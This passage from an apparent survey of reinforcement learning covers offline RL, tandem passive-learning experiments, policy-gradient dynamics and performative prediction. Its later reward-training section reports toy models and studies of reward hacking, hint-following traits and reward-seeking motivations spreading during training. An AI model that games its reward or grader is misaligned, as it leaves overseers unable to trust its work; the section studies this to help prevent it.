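Offline methods still have trouble with long tasks, even when they keep the policy close to the logged data. Kim and Lee point out that the known bounds on extrapolation error for methods like BCQ grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)². That factor is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so the bounds are of little use for tasks in which distant rewards matter.

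*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that Q-values can have large errors even when the training loss is low. Along a deterministic trajectory with a known final value, the error in the first Q-value is exactly the sum of the gaps between each estimate along it and its one-step target. If the gaps are random, average to zero and are weakly correlated, the typical error is about √(H × L), where H is the number of steps and L is the mean squared training loss. With L = 0.01, the typical gap is 0.1, but over 1,000 steps the error in the first value is about 3.2. If the gaps tended to have the same sign, as those caused by the maximum do, the error would grow in proportion to H instead.

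One remedy is to follow the recorded trajectory for n steps before bootstrapping. If the loss stays the same, 10-step targets reduce the accumulated error from 3.2 to 1, but they also include the logged policy's mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' approximate formula, these mistakes add a bias of about 0.9 if each recorded action is worth 0.001 less on average than the learned policy's choice. If the shortfall is 0.01, the bias is 9, which outweighs the reduction in error.

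At each step, their method keeps following the recording only if the Q-network assigns the recorded action at least as high a value as the best of N actions sampled from a clone of the logged policy. Otherwise it bootstraps immediately. This beat both one-step and fixed multi-step targets on long simulated tasks, although most of its targets still reached only one or a few steps ahead. Seven years after BCQ, sampling actions from a model of the logged policy is still a standard way to keep the learner close to its data.

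### Adding a little online experience

After offline training, an agent often starts acting and keeps learning. In principle, it can then correct the overestimates it couldn't correct offline. Kostrikov and colleagues let their pretrained agents act for a million steps. IQL's total score on the six mazes rose from 370 to 474. CQL improved from 70 to 99 on the simplest maze but fell from 23 to 0 on one of the medium mazes.

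*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that fine-tuning with IQL made policies worse in most of the locomotion tasks it tested. In a longer run on Hopper, performance dropped sharply, then recovered and ended above the starting point after a million steps.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining method to find out why results vary. They linked failures to diverging Q-values and uncontrolled growth in training error on the offline data. Two safeguards are common. The agent can keep training on the offline data, often with half of each batch drawn from it and half from new experience. Or it can first collect data with the pretrained policy, without any updates, so that the initial online data reflect that policy's behavior.

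Methods that protected the pretrained policy won in 24 of the 32 cases where that policy performed better than the average episode in the log. Where it performed worse, methods that kept the log won in 19 of 23 cases.

Recent work also questions whether the Q-values from offline training are worth keeping. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that start with the same pretrained policy but with a Q-network that is either trained offline or randomly initialized. On six robot manipulation tasks, offline training of the Q-network gave little or no lasting benefit, and on several it slowed learning. Even when the pretrained policy succeeded almost every time, its Q-values ranked actions differently from those of the final policy after online training. Further offline training to maximize value did not remove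 this difference.

Their explanation is that offline Q-values estimate how well the pretrained policy would do, while fine-tuning needs the values of a better policy that does not exist yet. Their logs came from experts and so contained few alternative actions to compare, and a more varied log might give a more useful starting point. Dong and colleagues trained several policies on the same data and let each of them act, which gave the Q-network a wider range of actions to learn from and improved fine-tuning by an average of 26% over ordinary Q-network pretraining. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) also recommends a fresh Q-network, after a brief warm-up on the offline data, because a network trained on that data for long carries a systematic bias into the online stage.

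The constraint that protects an offline learner can cause problems once the learner starts acting. Many methods train a clone of the logged behavior and keep the policy close to it. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, studied what happens when the original log is no longer available and the clone keeps training on the agent's new experience. The clone then copies the agent's own recent behavior. It quickly loses what it learned from the log, its actions become less varied, and the Q-network has fewer alternatives to learn from. Freezing the clone after pretraining prevented this feedback loop and substantially improved fine-tuning for three methods across seven groups of tasks.

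## Experiments in which one learner acts and another only watches

In Fujimoto and colleagues' concurrent test, an offline agent failed when trained on the same data that another agent was successfully learning from. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) developed this test into a series of controlled experiments, with a design inspired by research on kittens.

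### The kitten carousel

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day that they spent in pairs on a lighted carousel. One kitten walked freely, and a mechanical linkage carried the other along with it, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested them on a visual cliff, where the floor seems to end in a steep drop. Only the kittens that had walked could tell the shallow side from the deep side. Held and Hein concluded that visual skills need self-produced movement to develop.

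In a follow-up, Hein and colleagues had kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used for walking and failed it with the other, which counts against the idea that riding had made them timid.

However, other researchers had trouble reproducing the carousel result. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens that could not walk still learned to judge depth if they had toy cars to watch, so the passenger kittens in the 1963 experiment may have paid less attention. Neural networks avoid this problem because a program can train two of them on exactly the same examples.

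### Two networks, one stream of data

Ostrovski and colleagues paired two copies of Double DQN, a refinement of Mnih and colleagues' Atari agent. Each copy's network estimates a Q-value for every joystick action. The active agent plays the game, taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value (the greedy action). Both networks train on the same batches in the same order, drawn from a store of the active agent's last million steps. The passive agent plays only in separate test games, which do not enter the training data. The networks have the same architecture and learning rule, and differ only in their random initial weights.

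An ordinary comparison of online and offline algorithms cannot isolate the effect of acting, because the data and usually the learning rule also differ. In the tandem design, the only difference between the agents is that the active agent's mistakes influence the data.

The passive agent usually failed to learn adequately from data that were enough for its partner. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect and found it across 57 Atari games, in small control tasks such as balancing a pole, and with R2D2, a larger agent that trains on many machines at once.

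The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent typically took, but their values for other actions were less correlated. After 100 million steps, their greedy actions differed in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average across the games. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network also strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

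The 75% figure is less damning than it looks, because an active agent also often disagrees with its own recent policy. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that a single learner's greedy action changes in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. Unlike the passive agent, however, the active agent gets to test its new choices.

### Bootstrapping

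Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes: bootstrapping, the data distribution and function approximation (estimating values with a network instead of a table).

To test the role of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues computed the passive network's targets from the active network's estimates instead of its own. Both networks then received the same inputs and targets, which were enough for the active agent to learn the game. The passive network's overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. The main exception was Pong, which has only three actions and in which a wrong move often has no lasting consequences. The researchers conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the tandem effect but does not cause it.

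Poor targets can still harm learning. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) describes a similar test in which a passive critic trains on another Q-network's targets. The passive critic had larger errors on held-out data when the targets came from a small network, regardless of the critic's own size. Better targets improve predictions about recorded behavior, but the tandem results show that an agent with good targets can still act badly.

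### Starting from a skilled copy

In the basic design, the passive agent starts from random weights, so small initial differences could grow during training. Ostrovski and colleagues removed these differences in the forked tandem by training one agent for part of the usual time and then copying it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the original's games. The copy therefore started with a good policy and learned from data that this same policy produced.

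The copy's performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. When the copy trained on the last million stored steps instead of new games played by the frozen policy, the decline was similar but slower. The stored steps came from many successive versions of the policy, so they included a wider range of actions. In a third version, the original agent repeatedly trained for a million steps and then returned to its earlier weights. This also slowed the decline compared with a frozen policy, but not clearly by more than the stored steps did.

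The forked design also allowed a test without bootstrapping, in which the copy learned to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. This is supervised learning with fixed labels, and the prediction error fell as expected. But when the copy acted on these predictions, its performance collapsed as badly as before. A network trained on the same task from random weights also learned to predict well, but it never played better than chance.

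A network can predict the values of recorded actions perfectly and still lead an agent to choose worse ones. Suppose that the recorded action in some state is worth 100 and three unrecorded actions are worth 95 each. The network predicts the recorded action's value exactly, but its errors on the other three are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. There is then a 67% chance that at least one of the three looks better than the recorded action, in which case the agent will choose a worse action.

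This weakness seems specific to agents that act by comparing value estimates. Behavioral cloning on the same games would train the copy to repeat the recorded actions. The copy already did that, so the training would do little to move it away from them.

All these tests measure game scores. A falling score shows that the agent plays worse, but not whether it has lost its skill or is skillfully pursuing something else. The forked tandem is therefore evidence about whether an agent's competence is stable, but not about whether its goals are.

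### The data distribution

If the problem is a lack of data on alternative actions, adding such data should help. Ostrovski and colleagues first varied ε, the active agent's rate of random actions, from 0.1% to 10%. Raising ε brought the passive agent's score substantially closer to the active agent's, and lowering it widened the gap. A higher ε also helped the copy in the forked design keep its skill. In the basic design, part of the gap closed because random actions make the active agent play worse in games that need precise control.

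They then added a different kind of randomness, in which the game sometimes ignored the agent's chosen action and repeated the previous one. This made no substantial difference. Randomness in the game makes outcomes less predictable, but it does not add examples of actions the agent would not have chosen.

Enlarging the passive agent's store of data from the last one million steps to the last two or four million helped only somewhat, mostly by delaying its failure. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues reported strong offline results on Atari in 2020, but they trained on data from an agent's whole training run, about 200 times as much as the usual store holds. Very large and varied datasets may therefore avoid the problem, though Ostrovski and colleagues did not test one of that size.

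### Function approximation

Unlike a table, a network shares parameters, so every update can also change the estimated values of actions that the data rarely cover. Ostrovski and colleagues varied the networks and their training in several ways to see how much this matters.

| Change | Effect on the gap between the agents |
|---|---|
| A better optimizer (Adam) for both networks | Unchanged, though both agents improved |
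| Two or four passive updates for each active one | Larger |
| Wider networks, in small control tasks | Smaller |
| Deeper networks, in small control tasks | Larger |
| Passive network learns to copy the active network's values for every action | Much smaller, and closed in some games |
| Passive network shares the active network's lower layers | Smaller with each shared layer |

The extra updates rule out the simplest explanation, that the passive network needed more training. Copying the active network's values for every action helped greatly because it supplied information about actions the active agent did not take. The gap still remained in some games, perhaps because the copied values covered only the states the active agent visited.

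Sharing layers had the clearest effect. When the passive agent shared four of the network's five layers and trained only the last, it performed as well as the active agent. The last layer is a linear function of the features that the shared layers compute, so the passive agent had little freedom to extrapolate differently from the active one. In the forked design, freezing layers helped little unless only the last was left to train.

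Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a flexible network combined with data that lack the relevant actions. They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless strong regularization or other built-in constraints prevent it. The offline methods in the previous section, such as BCQ and CQL, add such constraints, but the tandem experiments did not test them. Changing the algorithm had mixed effects. As a passive learner, QR-DQN, which learns the distribution of returns instead of only their average, matched or beat the active agent in two games, but did worse than passive Double DQN or was less stable in two others.

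### Agents that learn a model of the world

The original experiments used agents that learn values directly from the data. Chen, Shi and colleagues tested DreamerV3 in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025). DreamerV3 first learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment responds to actions, and then trains its policy on experience simulated by that model. One might expect a world model to transfer well between agents, since the physics of a task doesn't depend on who is acting.

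Across 31 tasks in robot control and simple games, passive agents generally did worse than active ones, and tandem agents did worst. In a maze where a ball has to reach a goal, only the active agent succeeded. For each agent, Chen and colleagues counted how often the places along its final route appeared in the training data. The median was 650 for the active agent and 37 for its tandem partner. The partner's policy had learned to exploit errors in its world model and led the ball into places that the data hardly covered, where the model's predictions were even worse.

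Giving the tandem agent the active agent's world model at every training step did not fully close the gap between them. The remaining gap was minimal in a hopping task and large in a four-legged running task, so both the policy and the world model can contribute to it.

Chen and colleagues also mixed a small fraction of different random weights into an exact copy of the active agent's initial network. Even a small deviation eventually led to a large difference in performance, although this test used only one random seed. The result suggests that the data from one agent's training suits that particular network, and that a slightly different network would have needed different data.

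Passive agents benefited in many tasks from exploration data, which came from an agent that sought out situations where several world models disagreed. Passive agents trained on this data sometimes matched an active agent trained on the task itself. But in two of the harder tasks, exploration data alone gave much worse results, probably because too little of it was relevant. In the running task, data from an agent that sought both novelty and task reward worked better.

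### How much of its own data a learner needs

Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent play and mixed its own games into its training batches. With 10% to 20% of its own data, the gap shrank substantially, and with 50% it disappeared. Chen and colleagues found that an extra 10% of self-generated data was enough to match the active agent on average. Collecting data only when the world model performed unusually badly on the agent's own test episodes reduced the extra data needed to 5.7%, ranging from none in some tasks to 20% in one. That figure excludes the test episodes, which also require interaction. Adding only 1% made training unstable in some tasks and occasionally made performance worse.

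Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*. The passive agent played 10% of the episodes, and both agents learned from one shared store. Across 55 Atari games, the passive agent still did much worse than the active one. The set-up may explain why this result differs from that of Ostrovski and colleagues. Their passive agent played as much as the active one and kept its own store, so the 10% of each batch that was its own data came from a pool about ten times as large. The variety of a learner's own data may matter as much as the data's share of each batch.

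Lin and colleagues studied groups of ten agents that pool their experience, a common way to explore more widely. Each agent produces a tenth of the data and learns from all of it. In most games, the individual agents did worse than a single agent trained on the same total amount of data, apparently for the same reason the passive agent did poorly. But they did better than the passive agent in the 10% test, even though their data came from more policies unlike their own. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that wider coverage helps learning and that a mismatch between the data and the learner's policy hurts it.

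### Replaying a language model's training

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on language models trained on preferences between pairs of responses. The training method makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without estimating Q-values. In the online version, the model generates the pairs as it trains, and a separate preference model labels the better response. In the offline version, the pairs are fixed in advance.

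They saved every pair from an online run and trained a second model on the recording, starting from the same initial weights. With the pairs in their original order, the second run almost exactly reproduced the first, and its training statistics stayed within about 0.1% of the first run's for most of training. This matches the mathematical prediction and means that acting has no benefit apart from the data it produces. But small mistakes in the replay, such as one or two missing batches, made the runs diverge drastically.

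Shuffling the recording removed most of the benefit, even though the model saw all the same pairs. On three of the four tasks, it did little better than with ordinary fixed data. On the fourth, a set of chat comparisons, it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data do not have to match the current model exactly. They seem to help most if the model would still write something similar when it trains on them.

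When Tang and colleagues trained the initial model on pairs of responses written by the much better final model, it improved only slightly. It improved more when trained on pairs close to what it would have written itself, so this closeness mattered more than the quality of the responses.

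## How reward training depends on what the agent already does

When Tang and colleagues replayed a language model's training, the model learned most from responses close to what it would have written itself. In reward training, the agent produces its own examples, so it gets such data automatically. But it gets rewards only for what it does, so training can strengthen a behavior only if the agent already shows it at least occasionally.

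### The policy-gradient loop

Most reward training of language models uses policy gradients. The policy samples actions, a grader or the environment assigns each a reward, and the update makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The updated policy then samples the next batch. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common version, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's average.

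The expected return J(θ) is a fixed function of the parameters, although this loop can make it seem to change. Once the task and the reward rule are set, each θ has one expected return and one slope, regardless of how training reached it. The data from which the program estimates the slope changes during training.

The estimate comes from the product formula for the probability of a drive. The factors that describe the world do not contain θ, so they drop out of the derivative of the logarithm, which leaves

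slope of J = expected value of [return of the drive × Σ_t slope of log π(a_t | s_t)].

The learner can therefore estimate the gradient without knowing the physics, but the estimate averages over drives by the current policy. The gradient of the imitation objective described earlier had one term for better choices in the states already visited and another for the change in which states are visited. Here the reward for a given drive does not depend on θ, so the whole gradient comes from changes in how likely each drive is.

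J does change if the reward rule changes during training, for instance when developers retrain the model that grades the answers.

### One choice, two learning rules

The simplest case is a single choice among a few options. Each option i has an adjustable score θ_i, and the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j).

Raising θ_i by a small amount raises p_i at a rate of p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at a rate of p_i p_j. The average reward is J = Σ_j p_j r_j, so its slope with respect to θ_i is

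p_i r_i − p_i Σ_j p_j r_j = p_i(r_i − J).

This is the update to option i's score under reward training, before multiplying by the learning rate. The factor r_i − J, called the advantage, is how much better the option is than the average. The factor p_i reflects how often the option comes up in the samples.

Supervised learning instead minimizes the cross-entropy −Σ_j q_j log p_j, where q is a target distribution, such as an expert's choices. The update to option i's score is q_i − p_i, which is largest when the learner gives almost no probability to an option the expert always chooses.

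Suppose a policy chooses between two options with rewards 1 and 0.5, and picks the better one 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.505, so reward training raises the better option's score by 0.01 × 0.495, or about 0.005. Supervised training on an expert who always picks the better option would raise it by 0.99, which is 200 times as much.

The difference grows as the better option gets rarer. With a learning rate of 1 and exact updates, the better option needs this many updates to reach a probability of one half:

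| Starting probability | Supervised learning | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 14 |
| 1% | 3 | 110 |
| 0.1% | 4 | About 1,015 |

In a task with many steps, the update for an action also scales with the share of time the policy spends in the state where it takes the action. On the two-state road, a learner that improves until it matches the expert spends about an eighth as much time near the edge as before, so its updates for that state shrink by the same factor even if the advantage stays the same.

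### How the better option can vanish

The table assumes that the program can compute the average over all options. Real training uses samples, so the agent can't learn from the reward of an option that never comes up in them. If the agent picks the better option 1% of the time, a batch of eight samples has a 92% chance of not including it.

Failing to draw the better option can also make it rarer. In the most basic version of the method, the program draws one option per update and multiplies the step by the raw reward. The worse option's reward of 0.5 is positive, so each draw of that option raises its score. If the better option starts at a probability of 1% and the learning rate is 1, its probability after n draws without it is about 1/(100 + n). The chance that it does not come up in 1,000 draws is 9%, and in that case its probability falls to about 0.09%. With a learning rate of 10, the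 chance is 63% and the probability falls to about 0.01%. If the probability had stayed at 1%, the chance of 1,000 misses would have been 0.004%.

The updates are still right on average, because one draw of the better option raises its score far more than each miss lowers it. But a run has a limited number of updates, and some runs end before the draw that would have changed what they learned.

Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does within each group, stops the decline in this example, because eight draws of the worse option all have the average reward and cause no update. The decline returns with a third option. Suppose the policy has an 80% chance of picking an option worth 0, a 19% chance of picking one worth 0.5, and a 1% chance of picking one worth 1. If a batch contains only the first two, training moves probability from the first to the second. The best option's score does not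 change, but its probability can still change because the probabilities must add up to one. If the middle option's score rises by 4 and the worst option's falls by 4 before the best one is drawn, the best option's probability drops from 1% to just under 0.1%.

Noisy rewards can have the same effect. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in biology, describes the "hot stove effect", the tendency to neglect an option after an initial bad outcome. An agent that overestimates an option corrects its estimate by choosing it, but an agent that neglects an underestimated option doesn't get the rewards that would correct its error.

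### Entropy bonuses

The usual remedy is to reward the policy for staying varied. Entropy, −Σ_j p_j log p_j, is zero when the policy always picks the same option and largest when all options are equally likely. Adding β times the entropy to the objective changes the update in the same way as giving each option i an extra reward of −β log p_i. With β = 0.1, an option with probability 1% gets a bonus of 0.46, and one with probability 99% gets 0.001. The program can compute the bonus from the policy's probabilities, even for options that no sample contains.

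The bonus mostly keeps the agent from losing options and does little to speed up their discovery. In the example with rewards 1 and 0.5, it roughly doubles the better option's first update, from 0.005 to 0.0095, but the update remains small because it is still multiplied by p_i. The best policy under the new objective picks options in proportion to exp(r_i/β), so the worse of the two options keeps a probability of about 0.7% however long training lasts.

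That floor also makes suboptimal choices add up over long episodes. If an episode contained 1,000 such choices, the policy would make the best one every time in only about 0.1% of episodes. Language models make thousands of choices per response. In addition, a bonus for variety in single tokens does not necessarily preserve variety in strategies that span many tokens.

### Small leads between equally good options

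Initial probabilities have the most lasting effect when two behaviors earn the same reward. Geodesic, a group that studies how a language model's character before reinforcement learning affects the result, analyzed this case in a toy model with three options, two equally good and one worse.

Call the two good options a and b. The logarithm of the ratio p_a/p_b is θ_a − θ_b, and under exact updates it grows at the rate

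(r − J) × (p_a − p_b),

where r is the reward that both options earn. If a starts out more likely, this is positive as long as the worse option has any probability left, so a's relative lead keeps growing. Geodesic calls this pattern "rich-get-richer".

A small initial lead can grow very large. Suppose a starts at 2%, b at 1%, and the third option, which earns nothing, at 97%. By the time the third option is down to 1%, a is at 97% and b at 2%. Even if a starts at 1.1%, the split at that point is about 79% to 20%. Supervised training towards an even split between a and b would reach it from either starting point.

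If a and b start out equal, chance determines which one a training run ends up near. In Geodesic's simulations with sampled updates, some runs ended near a and others near b, and the spread was wider with small batches and a high learning rate.

Geodesic also considered unequal rewards. An AI can attempt a task faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or use a hack that always earns the reward without completing the task. If hacking starts out rare enough, training first teaches the faithful approach. But the hack still earns 0.2 more on average, and with exact updates it always takes over eventually. According to the softmax formula, once the faithful approach dominates, a hack with 1% probability needs about 270 updates to reach 50%, and one with 0.1% probability needs about 2,500. A good starting point therefore delays hacking for a time roughly inversely proportional to the hack's probability.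 With sampled updates, even a starting point that would be safe for the planned length of training sometimes led to hacking, because the hack happened to come up early.

In Geodesic's third model, two patterns of reasoning, one aligned and one misaligned, succeed equally often in training but lead to different actions in new situations. Training rewards both equally, so whichever starts out more common takes over. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two had identical success rates throughout training but behaved differently outside it.

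These results depend on the softmax rule with a separate score for every option. In a neural network, options share parameters, so training on one response also changes the probability of responses that were never sampled. Geodesic says its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

### Evidence from language models

A language model starts reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a large body of text. To control those habits, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on general mathematical text and question-and-answer datasets, mixed in various proportions. Reinforcement learning then amplified one mode of the pretraining mixture and collapsed the others, as one would expect from the toy model. Training on GSM8K also improved results on the harder MATH problems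 and, to a lesser extent, on AIME.

Reinforcement learning does not always favor the more common behavior, though. *PRIOR* (2026) compares three versions of a model after supervised fine-tuning on examples with few, a moderate number of, or many calls to outside tools. After the same reinforcement learning, all three reached about the same training accuracy.

| Tool calls in the fine-tuning examples | Responses that use a tool at the end | Calls per response, among those that use a tool |
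|---|---|---|
| Few | About 75% | Stays near 1.1 |
| Moderate | About 20% | Falls from about 2.4 to 1.6 |
| Many | Below 10% | Falls from about 4 to between 2.3 and 3.5 |

The starting point clearly mattered, but the model with the most tool calls in its examples ended up using tools least often. One possible reason is that long chains of calls fail more often, so using a tool at all had a lower advantage for that model. The toy model allows for this because the update depends on the advantage as well as the initial probability. When the models did use tools, their ranking by number of calls stayed the same.

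Runs with the same starting point can also diverge by chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, with rewards based on the model's own ratings of its answers from 0 to 9. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, one group of responses sounded like a party loyalist's, and others were incoherent strings of hyphenated words. The project was small and exploratory, and its reward rule exaggerates the effect. The model's ratings changed as the model did, so J was not a fixed function in the usual sense, and nothing outside the model kept the runs similar.

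Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found much more regular behavior across 13 language models and 10 algorithms. The dominant part of the parameter change evolved almost linearly during training, so they could extrapolate the final update from a short early stretch. This made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The result is consistent with the toy models, since two runs can each follow a predictable path after their early updates and still end up in different places. But it suggests that, with an ordinary reward for correct answers, late changes of direction such as the turn to hacking may be uncommon.

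### Traits that spread without being rewarded

A model's responses also have properties that the reward does not measure, such as tone or a tendency to agree with the user. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains their spread by how much a pattern of reasoning leads to behavior that training reinforces and how likely the pattern was to begin with. These correspond loosely to the factors r_i − J and p_i, respectively, in p_i(r_i − J).

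Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of a trait in a response, T its average over the model's responses, and ω the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability. The change in the average is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

The first term, selection, is the covariance between the growth of a response's probability and the amount of the trait in it. The second, transmission, measures how the same response's trait score changes. It is zero for a trait that can be read off the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It matters for traits inside the network, such as the strength of an internal signal, because an update can change how the network represents them.

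For example, suppose 30% of responses follow a user's hint, and an update makes those responses 1.2 times as likely on average. Their share rises to 36%, and the covariance is 0.06. This can happen even if the reward doesn't favor agreement itself, as long as agreeing answers were correct more often than others.

Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a small simulated problem with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality. A trait positively correlated with quality became more common, a negatively correlated trait became less common, and a trait that no action had could not spread.

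They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time. To measure how easily hints misled the model, they gave it 512 other questions, each asked twice with a different wrong hint, and compared how often it picked a wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when it suggested another. Where training hints had been right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so a model that is poor at arithmetic can easily raise its reward by copying these hints.

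The equation's estimates closely followed the measured change, which is partly expected because the equation is an identity and holds for any update. Soubki and colleagues took responses from the model before an update and computed their probabilities under the updated model, so the equation describes a change that has already happened. Their experiment does show that selection can be measured with a modest number of samples, accurately enough to monitor a trait during training. The method would probably work less well for rare traits, because a sample with no examples of a trait gives a covariance of zero.

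### Varied training and reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative description of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They want to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can act on the cause. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model, suggests that more varied training makes an agent more likely to become reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects the grader to reward them.

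The softmax formula shows why this could happen. Suppose each training environment has its own trick, which starts at a probability of 1%, and one general strategy, which starts at 0.1%, works in all of them. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.5. Each trick has its own score, but all environments share one score for the general strategy, so an update in any environment strengthens that strategy everywhere. Training consists of 2,400 updates in total, at a learning rate of 1.

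With one environment, the trick reaches a probability of one half after about 110 updates, which leaves little advantage for the general strategy to gain from. With ten environments, each gets 240 of the 2,400 updates, and the tricks still dominate. With 100 environments, each gets only 24 updates, and the tricks reach only about 1.3%. The general strategy learns from all 2,400 updates and passes one half after a little over 2,000, although it started out a tenth as likely as the tricks.

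This example assumes that the general strategy transfers perfectly and the tricks do not transfer at all. The toy model in *Physics of RL* relaxes both assumptions. Each response either contains reasoning about the reward or doesn't, and each approach has its own skill level in each environment. Skills improve faster the more the model uses them. Three kinds of quantity determine the outcome:

- **Skill gap:** how much better the model does at the start when it reasons about reward.
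- **Learnability:** how fast each approach improves with practice.
- **Transfer:** how much practice in one environment helps in others.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can come to dominate because it starts out more skilled or because it improves faster. Adding environments has an effect like speeding up the learning of whatever transfers between them. If reward-seeking is more skilled on average and transfers no worse than the direct skills, more varied training makes it more likely to dominate. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to dominate, and this relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. Simulations in which environments differed in difficulty and similarity gave the same overall result.

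The post presents this as a hypothesis to test, and its assumptions are strong. For instance, its model assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help the reward-seeking approach, which the post acknowledges is unrealistic. Readers raised further objections. One suggested that reward-seeking may depend on the ordinary skills for each task, in which case training would do little to develop it in addition to them. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also helps across many environments without being reward-seeking. Varied training should favor any broadly useful ability, and most such abilities are ones developers want.

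Even a model motivated by the outcome of training might not be a reward-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations that training would favor equally, and considers it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Developers can also influence what the model tries in the first place, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that they should, because the reward can only evaluate motivations that the model reaches through exploration. Measurements on trained models, covered in a later section, are needed to tell how often training actually produces reward-seeking rather than another motive.

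## Predictors that change the data they are trained on

Agents that drive, play games or write text affect what they see next. A supervised predictor only outputs a number or a label, but people act on its predictions, which changes the data that developers collect for the next version. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it and the route fills up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it shows the clip prominently, which makes a click more likely.

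*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, then at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

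### Retraining as a loop

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. They write D(θ) for the distribution of the data when a model with parameters θ is in use. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. The loss after deployment, which they call the performative risk, is

PR(θ) = expected value of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

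As in the acting learner's objective, θ appears twice. Developers can observe D(θ) only after they release the model, so they usually don't minimize this risk directly. Instead they collect data while the current model is in use, fit a new model to it, release that one and repeat:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimizes the expected value of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ_t).

Each round is an ordinary supervised problem, but the sequence of rounds is a feedback loop. Suppose that the model is a single number θ, a forecast of some average, and that publishing it makes the true average 1 + aθ. With squared error, the best fit is the mean of the data, so each round replaces θ with 1 + aθ. Starting from 0, the forecasts are:

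| Response of the data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | Settles at 2 |
| a = 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.13 | 13.19 | Grows without limit |
| a = −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 | Settles at 0.67 |
| a = −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.63 | 3.44 | Swings ever more widely |

With a = 0.5, the forecast's distance from 2 halves each round. With a = 1.5, a forecast of −2 still matches its own outcome, but each round multiplies the forecast's distance from −2 by 1.5.

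### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for retraining to settle. It involves three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε:** if θ changes by some amount, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that amount. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness, β:** the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or in θ.
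- **Strong convexity, γ:** the curvature of the loss in θ is at least γ.

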